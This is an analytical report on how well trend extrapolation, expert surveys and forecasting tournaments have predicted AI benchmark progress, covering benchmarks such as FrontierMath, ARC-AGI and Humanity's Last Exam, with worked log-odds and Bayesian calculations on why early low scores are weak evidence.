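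Some individual forecasters improved. Steinhardt gave more optimistic forecasts after the first year's shock, and both 2023 results fell near the middle of his distributions. His 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 97.5%, compared with 95% for the experts. He attributed the difference to his calibration practice, and thought new forecasters tend not to realise how wide a 95% interval has to be. Todd improved after noticing why he had underestimated the speed of progress. Both men had written down their reasoning, so they could tell which part had failed. But they also chose to publish their own scores, which forecasters who learned nothing are less likely to do.

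LEAP should eventually provide better evidence, because it surveys the same people every month. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average estimate of how much AI will affect society by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels among its experts and 0.39 among its superforecasters. The scale has ten levels, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

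That was a modest change, and the forecasts of task length in the same survey were nearly out of date before it closed. A forecaster who corrects fully for last year's error will still guess too low if progress speeds up again, as it did in both 2024 and 2026. With practice, forecasters can learn fairly quickly to use log-odds and wider intervals, but they need several more years of scores to learn how often the pace changes.

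## Which method has predicted best on the same questions?

Trend lines, scaling laws, surveys and tournaments have all tended to predict too little progress on AI benchmarks. Their records are hard to compare because researchers mostly tested them on different targets and at different times. A fair comparison tests several methods on the same question with the same information. The best such comparisons are about energy technology, where cost curves predicted better than experts. Of five AI targets, only two had enough scores to fit a trend. A simple trend predicted better than people on both, but its lead depends on choices that are much easier to make in hindsight.

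### Experts against cost curves

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked past forecasts of energy technology costs against actual 2019 costs. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which specialists estimate a future cost and a range around it. The other forecasts came from four models that predicted cost from either the amount of a technology already installed (Wright's law) or the date (Moore's law). The team started the models in various past years and forecast at most ten years ahead. Only six technologies had both expert estimates and observed costs.

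The models predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts seem to have been overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'.

Both approaches still underestimated progress. The median forecasts were above the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The team also warned that its result does not prove models are better in general, since the technologies were few and their costs tend to move together.

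Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied a wider mix of forecasts. Only two of the nine forecast attributes they tested had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But forecasts from experts were the most likely to describe events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

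That conclusion is weaker if the experts and the quantitative forecasters predicted different events, because the experts could have had a high success rate by choosing safer predictions. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, unlike forecasts of AI benchmark scores.

There are good reasons to doubt that the energy results carry over to AI. Cost curves are fitted to past prices, and established technologies often have decades of them. A new benchmark may have only one score, as MATH did for its first 15 months. A dollar per watt also means the same thing every year, whereas AI scores from different years may not be comparable, because developers revise the tests, find leaked answers and change the software that runs the AI models. The forecasting models in the energy study also assume that past rates of change will continue, but the rate of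 AI progress changed in 2024.

The shared underestimate is more likely to apply to AI benchmarks as well. Meng and colleagues attribute it to changes across the whole energy sector, caused by policy and market forces, which no single technology's history would have revealed. Reasoning models similarly raised scores on many AI benchmarks at about the same time.

### Five AI targets

The table compares three kinds of forecast for five AI targets. The human forecasts come from Hypermind's paid forecasters for MATH and MMLU, the AI Digest survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, Todd for FrontierMath in 2026, and LEAP's experts for the time horizon. The trend forecasts are new calculations that use only scores known when the human forecasts were made. The numbers in brackets show how far each forecast missed, in log-odds for scores and doublings for the time horizon. Negative numbers mean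 the forecast was too low.

| Target | Starting score | People | Trend over time | Trend over model size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% (−1.9) | – | 10.5% (−2.2) | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 48.9% | 57.1% (−0.5) | – | 60% (−0.4) | 68% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2%, then 25% | 40% (−0.03) | – | – | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 19% | 32% (−3.5) | 93% (−0.2) | – | 94% |
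| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours (−1.0) | 5.8 hours (−0.3) | – | about 7 hours (provisional) |

Three of the trend cells are empty because there was too little data to fit a trend. The launch papers for MATH and MMLU tested several models at one date, which gives no rate of progress. The FrontierMath score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 25% a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3. A line through those two scores would pass 99% within three months.

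The model-size forecasts are the closest equivalent to a forecast from compute. Each one takes the smallest and largest versions of the best model in the benchmark's launch paper, draws a line through the log-odds of their scores against the logarithm of their size, and extends it to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. The result estimates how the best launch model would have scored at that size. The last three cells are empty because the leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models.

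The outcome for the time horizon is a rough estimate, since the year is not over. METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours, came out on 8 May 2026, in the last days of LEAP's survey. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update found the newest models can do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor of 5.6 as for Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is now about 7 hours, which is within Todd's range of about 5 to 9 hours for the end of the year.

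### The calculation for FrontierMath

In August 2025, when Todd made his forecast, the best FrontierMath score was 19%. At the end of 2024 it had been about 2%, excluding the result that OpenAI measured itself.

1. In log-odds, 2% is −3.89 and 19% is −1.45, a gain of 2.44 in eight months, or 0.305 a month.
2. From the end of August 2025 to the end of September 2026 is 13 months, which adds 3.97 at the same rate.
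3. The forecast is −1.45 + 3.97 = 2.52, or 93%.
4. The actual score of 94% is 2.75, so the trend was 0.2 too low.

Todd's forecast of 32% is −0.75 in log-odds, which is 3.5 too low. The comparison slightly favours him because his forecast was for the end of December. The median LEAP expert's forecast was probably even lower. That expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and a straight line in log-odds from 19% to 75% gives about 28% for September 2026.

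The same trend also gives 44% for the end of 2025, close to the actual 40.7%, so its success in 2026 was not a one-off. But its forecasts depend on the starting score, as forecasts made at the end of 2025 did. If the line starts from Epoch AI's 10% for o3, the forecast for September 2026 is 73%, a miss of 1.8. If it starts from OpenAI's 25%, the trend slopes downwards and the forecast is 12%, worse than Todd's. A careful forecaster could have excluded the 25% because OpenAI's test was not comparable, but had less reason to prefer 2% to 10%.

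Log-odds also make misses near the ceiling look large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. If the score on the other tiers had been 98% instead of 94%, Todd's miss would have grown from 3.5 to 4.6, although the models would have solved only four more problems per hundred.

### How much the table can show

The five rows contain fewer than five independent tests, because MATH and MMLU scores both rose with the general ability of language models and two rows use the same benchmark nine months apart. Only two rows have both a human forecast and a trend over time, and the trend was more accurate in both. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still be more accurate in both rows half the time.

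The trends are also easy to adjust after the fact. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a forecaster could reasonably correct the scores for guessing before fitting the line. This correction raises the model-size forecast from 60% to 68.5%, almost exactly the actual score, but nobody had to commit to it in August 2021. The corrected forecast also relied on models getting larger, whereas Chinchilla, which set the record, was smaller than GPT-3 and had more training data.

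The choice of doubling time similarly affects the time horizon forecast. The forecast of 5.8 hours starts from the survey's 1.5 hours and uses a doubling time of 131 days, which METR had published in January 2026 for progress since 2023. METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 3.5 hours, the same as the median superforecaster's figure. The 89-day doubling time for progress since 2024 gives 10.9 hours. These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR says the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

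An earlier forecast shows that a trend can miss even on this measure. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. GPT-5 then had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Over the eight months to Mythos Preview, those rates would have raised the 80% horizon to between 56 and 87 minutes, but METR measured 186 minutes, 1.1 doublings above even the highest projection. More than half of that miss may come from METR's revision of its tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%.

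Counting misses in doublings assumes that each doubling is about equally hard, but Fithian found that this isn't true between 2 and 30 minutes. Doublings are a reasonable unit for the horizons in the table, which are all longer than 30 minutes, but GPT-5's 25 minutes falls within the range where the assumption fails.

Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 while the AI Digest survey was open, so respondents could take them into account before any trend reflected them. They also helped the FrontierMath trend predict 2026 scores, because the line from 2% to 19% includes the first gains from reasoning models. A forecaster in August 2025 could not have known from the scores that this pace would last.

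### People use trends too

Many of the human forecasts started from a trend, so the table partly compares trends with other trends. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon was slightly above the long-run trend's figure because recent progress looked faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, roughly where METR's November update appears to put the newest models. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

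The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, also chose between slopes. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two of them cut their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They cited METR's revised data, new models that had stayed on the faster trend, and their own further analysis of existing results. Faisal reports METR's November figure as 3.6 months.

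The AI Digest respondents gave similar reasons. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those with middling forecasts for RE-Bench tended to extrapolate from past rates of improvement, but different extrapolations gave different answers. Some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from the old record of 55% even though o3 had already reached 71.7%.

SWE-bench Verified is also the best example of people and a statistical model forecasting nearly the same thing. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the model that Pimpale and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena ratings predicted 87% for January 2026. The actual record was 80.9%, so both forecasts were too high by 0.5 in log-odds. Neither method accounted for the flaws that OpenAI later found in the test.

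This overlap matters when several methods agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the shift toward earlier forecasts of human-level AI is stronger evidence because it appears across several independent methods. But if survey respondents, tournament entrants and scenario writers are all looking at the same METR chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart itself. The report also notes that too few forecasts have resolved to check anyone's calibration.

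### Where each method did better

People did best when important news had arrived too recently to form a trend. The AI Digest respondents saw the jump in o3's FrontierMath score, expected slower progress after that, and came within a point of the result.

The same group did much worse on revenue, where many respondents assumed that past growth of two to three times a year would continue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for the leading companies' combined annualised revenue. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have raised the forecast to at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from assuming that growth would not speed up.

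Extrapolating trends over time predicted best when there were several months of comparable scores from the current kind of model. On FrontierMath in 2026, the trend had an advantage because it was fitted only to recent scores and, unlike Todd's forecasts, gave no weight to the old rate of progress. This helps when the new rate continues but would make predictions worse if it stopped.

Compute and model size have predicted best when the method stayed fixed, as in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. On MATH, where the method changed, a forecaster who correctly expected a much larger model would still have predicted a score of about 10%, because most of Minerva's gain came from mathematical training data and majority voting. In backtests by Pimpale and colleagues, release date predicted better than compute in two of three comparisons.

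Energy research offers a way to combine expert judgement with models when there is little data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customising each one needed, rather than to estimate the technology's cost. They then used those ratings to choose a learning rate from technologies with longer records. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%.

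Jacob Steinhardt informally applied this method to AI in July 2022, when he forecast MATH and MMLU scores by judging which sources of improvement, such as larger models, were likely to matter. His forecasts were more accurate than Hypermind's.

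## What does a weak early score tell a forecaster?

Most of the forecasts compared so far were too low, and most started from a low score. Benchmark makers look for tasks that current systems fail, so the first score on a new benchmark is usually low, whether the skill is months or decades away.

### Low scores by design

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has the best-documented selection process. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers first tried each question on several leading language models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing.

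The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts by experts to write questions that would defeat the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. The models answered the other four-fifths or so, though some attempts were probably rewordings of earlier ones. Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design".

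The makers of ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, choose tasks that people can solve and machines fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI." The latest version is a collection of small games without instructions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the makers kept only games that at least two of the ten had finished. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games and that leading models score below 1%. The 100% means that somebody finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all.

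Bayes' rule shows how much this selection weakens a low score as evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks a skill is equally likely to be out of reach of current methods or within reach. If it is out of reach, a new benchmark will almost certainly start with a low score, say with probability 0.95. If it is within reach, makers who discard whatever current systems can do will still end up with a low score with probability 0.90. After seeing a low score, the forecaster should put the chance that the skill is out of reach at

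(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51.

The forecaster started at 50%, so the low score has barely changed the estimate. If the tasks were instead an unfiltered random sample of last year's customer requests, a skill within reach might produce a low score with a probability of only 0.30, rather than 0.90. The probability that the skill is out of reach would then rise to 76%.

Several low scores don't help much either. Ten low scores on filtered benchmarks would raise the forecaster's estimate only to 63%, even if the scores were independent. They aren't, because the same few models produce all of them. One low score on the unfiltered test is stronger evidence than all ten.

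The probabilities are invented, and selection is not always so easy to see. The first SWE-bench consisted of 2,294 problems from real software projects, which were not filtered by whether models could solve them. *SWE-bench* (2023) reports that the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By the reasoning above, that should have been fairly strong evidence. But the paper set out to find a harder kind of task because language models had "outpaced our ability to evaluate them effectively". Selecting a whole field in this way can bias the first score as much as selecting questions can.

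Filtering can also make scores rise when the model hasn't improved. For example, a model might have no chance of solving half of 2,000 candidate questions and a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, for a true score of 25%. If the organisers test it once and drop every question it gets right, about 1,500 remain, including about 500 that it failed by bad luck. Its score on those 1,500 starts at zero, but on a second attempt it would be about 17%. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small gains at scores close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

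### How far the low scores rose

The table gives an early score and a later score for each of seven benchmarks. The early score is the best one at or near launch, except for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where it comes from the first yearly contest.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024), 98.5% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 1.96% | 93.9% (April 2026, Verified subset) |
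| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% (full test) | 74.2% (November 2026, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026, same conditions) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | – |

On five of the six benchmarks with a later score, models went from a weak early score to more than 60% in under three years. The SWE-bench figure needs the most caution because it comes from a cleaned-up subset that still had faulty tests and leaked answers.

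FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest case. Epoch AI added it in 2025 after reasoning models began to catch up with the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each of which condenses a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. According to QbitAI, Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. AI World reported in July 2025 that o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero.

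Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro had 38% by March 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

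Part of the rise came from corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% by solving 18 of the 48 private problems. If none of the 19 faulty problems could be answered correctly, it solved 18 of about 30 sound ones, or roughly 60%. The same adjustment raises the launch score only from 6% to about 10%.

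Repairs to the problems cannot explain most of the later gain. By autumn 2025, all the models that Epoch had tested had together solved only nine Tier 4 problems. Astra later solved 40. Even if those included all nine and all 12 corrected problems, that leaves at least 19 that were sound from the beginning and that no tested model had solved a year earlier.

Experts had also expected the easier tiers to last longer. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that Tier 3 would resist AI for several years. His UCLA colleague Igor Pak thought some of FrontierMath's problems would be solved in five or ten years and others might last 50. The best score on the first three tiers combined was 94% in September 2026, less than two years after the benchmark came out.

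Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but it used tools, so its score is only loosely comparable with o1's 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed Tier 4, scored only 57.2% with tools, according to OpenAI. Faulty questions may account for some of the remaining gap to 100%, since HLE-Verified found that most of the exam's questions needed repair or could not be confirmed as valid. Despite the low scores at launch, Phan and colleagues thought a score above 50% was plausible by the end of 2025, because scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly from near zero to near perfect.

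Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fastest, partly because its scoring formula turns modest gains in efficiency into large gains in score. A system's score on each level of a game is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the system needs. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15. A system that finishes every level in three times as many moves as the human baseline scores 11%, and one that needs a quarter more moves than the baseline scores 64%.

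The launch scores were low because the models failed to finish most levels, not because of the squaring. The ARC Prize Foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so any finished level scores at least about 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.5%, so it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily as the official score does. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7%.

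### A weak score that lasted

ARC-AGI-1, the first version, did not follow this pattern. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each, and similar programs remained the main approach. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%, from a method that adjusted a neural network on each puzzle's examples before answering.

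In log-odds, that is a gain of 1.5 in four years. ARC-AGI-3 gained 5.8 in six months.

Language models became much larger between 2019 and 2024, but size alone did little to improve their scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the newest models still did poorly in March 2026 when they answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did better by working through intermediate steps. The weak early scores were therefore good evidence about models that answer without reasoning, and still are, but forecasters could not tell from them when someone would find a better method.

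Those scores were also more informative than a launch score because so many people had tried to raise them. Suppose the probability of still seeing weak scores after four years of contests is 0.2 if a skill is within reach of current methods and 0.9 if it is not. A forecaster who started from even odds would now put the chance that the skill is out of reach at 82%. This conclusion was sensible in 2023 and would have misled only a forecaster who also assumed that methods would not change.

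Other weak scores have lasted too. Programs stayed near chance on the Winograd challenge for years before pretraining, and scores on adversarial CIFAR-10 rose more slowly than Hypermind's forecasters expected. The quick rises in the table are typical of recent benchmarks that suit language models, but not necessarily of all benchmarks, because people mostly remember the benchmarks that machines beat.

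### How much was within reach in October 2025?

A single score doesn't distinguish problems a model could solve on another attempt from problems it would never solve. In October 2025 Epoch tried to separate the two for the first three tiers of FrontierMath in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The best single-run score at the time was 29%.

Epoch ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted the problems it had solved at least once. The share rose from 29% after one run to 39% after four and 46% after 32. Each doubling of runs added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling, so Epoch expected the total to stay below 50%. As a check, Epoch had GPT-5 try ten problems it had never solved another 100 times each, and it solved none of them.

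Epoch then pooled these runs with 95 others from a range of models. Together, the runs had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch extrapolated the slowing gains and added one percentage point for GPT-5, six for ChatGPT Agent (a model that could search the web) and six for everything else, which gave a limit of 70%. It assumed that 10% of the problems contained errors, which left about 20% that were sound but probably too hard for the models available at the time.

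The assumed error rate turned out to be far too low. The June 2026 revision corrected 123 of the 300 problems in these tiers and removed five more, so about 43% had been faulty. The models of October 2025 had solved 57% of the problems at least once, so they may have solved almost every sound one. But some errors probably left a problem solvable, so the match between the share solved and the share without errors could be a coincidence. Running the 2025 models on the corrected problems would settle the question.

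The estimate did better as a forecast. Epoch had separately projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026, and it thought the 57% made this believable because a model that reliably solved all those problems would be most of the way to 70%. The best score was 50% by March on the uncorrected problems and 94% by September on the corrected ones. The projection cannot have been far off, although much of the final rise may have come from fixing the test.

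The same technique would have worked badly on Tier 4, where models had solved only 19% of the problems in autumn 2025. Counting every problem that any model has ever solved predicts progress well over the next few months, when developers are mostly making existing abilities reliable, but it misses abilities that no model has yet.

### Erdil's case against extrapolating from failure

Erdil argues that people who start from AI's current abilities expect future AI to be the same thing, only better and cheaper. One of his examples is a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify step by step. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody knew how to specify. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would base forecasts on the tasks' difficulty rather than on past trends.

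Erdil mainly disputes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of work, and automation would be profitable for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. If costs fall by 15% on those tasks, productivity there rises by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is 0.8%. Erdil accepts this estimate for "LLMs, but better". It leaves out every task that AI cannot yet do, and he expects most of the gains to come from those.

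For such tasks he starts from the human brain, which shows that a solution exists. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a network to do anything a person can, given a good enough training algorithm. Developers passed that amount of training compute around 2023, but they don't yet have the algorithm.

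Erdil calculates from the physics of energy use that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's algorithm. He estimates that AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far and will have used about 1,000 times more by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, a 1,000-fold increase covers three of the 15 powers, a 20% chance of reaching it. If the range starts at 10^26, the chance is 16%. He halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He says the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

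The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. Erdil calls this assumption conservative, but there is little evidence for it. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations, the same calculation would give 60%. He is least sure about progress in algorithms, which is also the part that made Cotra's biological anchors forecast too slow.

His method is also hard to apply to a benchmark. It estimates when AI could match the brain in general, and a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 would not have helped a forecaster predict the Tier 4 score in July 2025. Erdil does suggest an order in which AI will master tasks. He expects it to master a task sooner if it has plenty of data for it and if evolution has not given people an especially efficient way of doing it, so scientific reasoning should come before physical skills. The mathematical proofs of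 2026 fit this order much better than they fit the surveys, in which researchers expected AI to wire a house before it could prove publishable theorems.

Erdil's criticism of trends is strongest against straight lines fitted to raw scores. If a benchmark's scores start near zero, such a line would predict that saturation is decades away. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the scores avoids this error, and it closely predicted the 2026 FrontierMath score, but it needs scores above zero. When Erdil wrote, there were no good benchmarks for robotics or for whole remote jobs, and he thought the systems of the time would do very poorly on any that existed. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate in those areas, so they can only estimate how difficult the tasks are, even if crudely.

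### Outdated failures and overstated successes

A weak score can keep influencing people after newer systems have surpassed it. The computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned about this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). His main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a misleading sentence to each passage in the SQuAD reading test. The average F1 score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Other researchers kept citing the result as a weakness of language systems in general after pretrained models had replaced those systems and done much better on the same test.

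Bowman also found that researchers who study the weaknesses of language models tend to study old ones. In a sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. He argues that claims based on old models make researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, and leave people less prepared for powerful systems later.

Results now go out of date much faster than they did in 2021. In spring 2026, ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* correctly reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The benchmark's makers had wrongly expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games.

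It is just as easy to overclaim by comparing scores from different test conditions. After Astra's release, the figures that spread were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects TNW's earlier coverage, points out that Astra got 99.9% with software that kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

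High scores on the older ARC-AGI versions may also overstate the models' abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks developers have, intentionally or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched the puzzles' number codes to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name.

A high score may also mean less for a machine than for a person. University of Sydney researchers (2026) compare AI benchmarks with the bar exam, which is a reasonable test of future lawyers because the knowledge people need to pass it carries over to legal work. An AI system's score may not carry over in the same way. This is a good reason to doubt that a system scoring 90% on an exam can do expert work, but not to expect a score of 5% to stay there. Forecasters who predict lower scores because they doubt a test's value are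 making the mistake that Bowman describes.

### What to look for in an early result

Other results published with a launch score are often more useful than the score itself. For example, a record of partial progress is useful because FrontierMath, like the 20-step tasks described earlier, gives no credit for near misses. Epoch describes a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If all ten problems that Epoch retried had been like this, there would still have been a 38% chance that 100 attempts at each produced no solutions. A record of the steps completed would have shown that the model was getting about half of them right.

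A forecaster should also check whether scores rise with more computing. GPT-5's score rose from 29% to 46% with repeated attempts, and a slightly better model could regularly solve many of the problems it solved only occasionally. ARC-AGI-1 scores barely rose with larger language models, which correctly suggested that larger models of the same kind would not be enough. Flat scores are weaker evidence if the models are all small, since Google's PaLM beat chance on Word in Context only at 540 billion parameters.

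The effort put into getting a score matters as much as the size of the model. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers had built for such games. In another, it scored 0.0% both ways. The jump in the first game shows that the model could follow the game but lacked a strategy. The second game gives better evidence of a missing ability, though only for one model and one piece of software.

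Limits on computing can lower scores, just as a lack of effort can. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that the best entry in the 2025 contest, which required modest hardware, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% without that restriction. A forecaster who looked only at the contest would have thought the puzzles were much harder for AI than they were.

Easy automatic checking is probably the best sign that a low score will not last. If a computer can mark the answers, developers can have a model generate and attempt many similar tasks, then train on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that reasoning models can automate any field where they already have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) similarly says that the usual recipe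 for a reasoning test, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours, is obsolete. A weak score on that kind of test deserves little weight, and less than a weak score on open-ended work, where METR's staff found the models' results poor in November 2026.

Differences between models' early scores can help forecasters identify methods that will raise later scores. In the launch results for Humanity's Last Exam, the four models that reasoned before answering scored between 6.6% and 13.4%, and the four that didn't scored between 2.7% and 4.6%. The two highest scorers took only the text questions because they could not process images, but the other two reasoning models, at 6.6% and 8.0%, also beat every model that didn't reason. Although all the scores were low, the gap correctly suggested that reasoning would help. On FrontierMath, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that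 no other model had, probably because it could search the web. Forecasters learn little when scores barely differ, as at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, where all four models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

Nobody knows yet how much models will improve on FrontierMath Erdős, which came out in September 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, the proof-checking program, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none.

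Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and all 68 were still open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved several other Erdős problems. The budget was small for research mathematics, Lean checks the proofs automatically, and one model is already well ahead of the rest. These facts suggest that the score will rise. But nobody has solved any of these problems, whereas people had worked out the answer to every sound problem on Tier 4. Some of the 68 may need mathematics that does not exist yet, so the 3% gives little idea of whether the score will stop at 10% or 90%.
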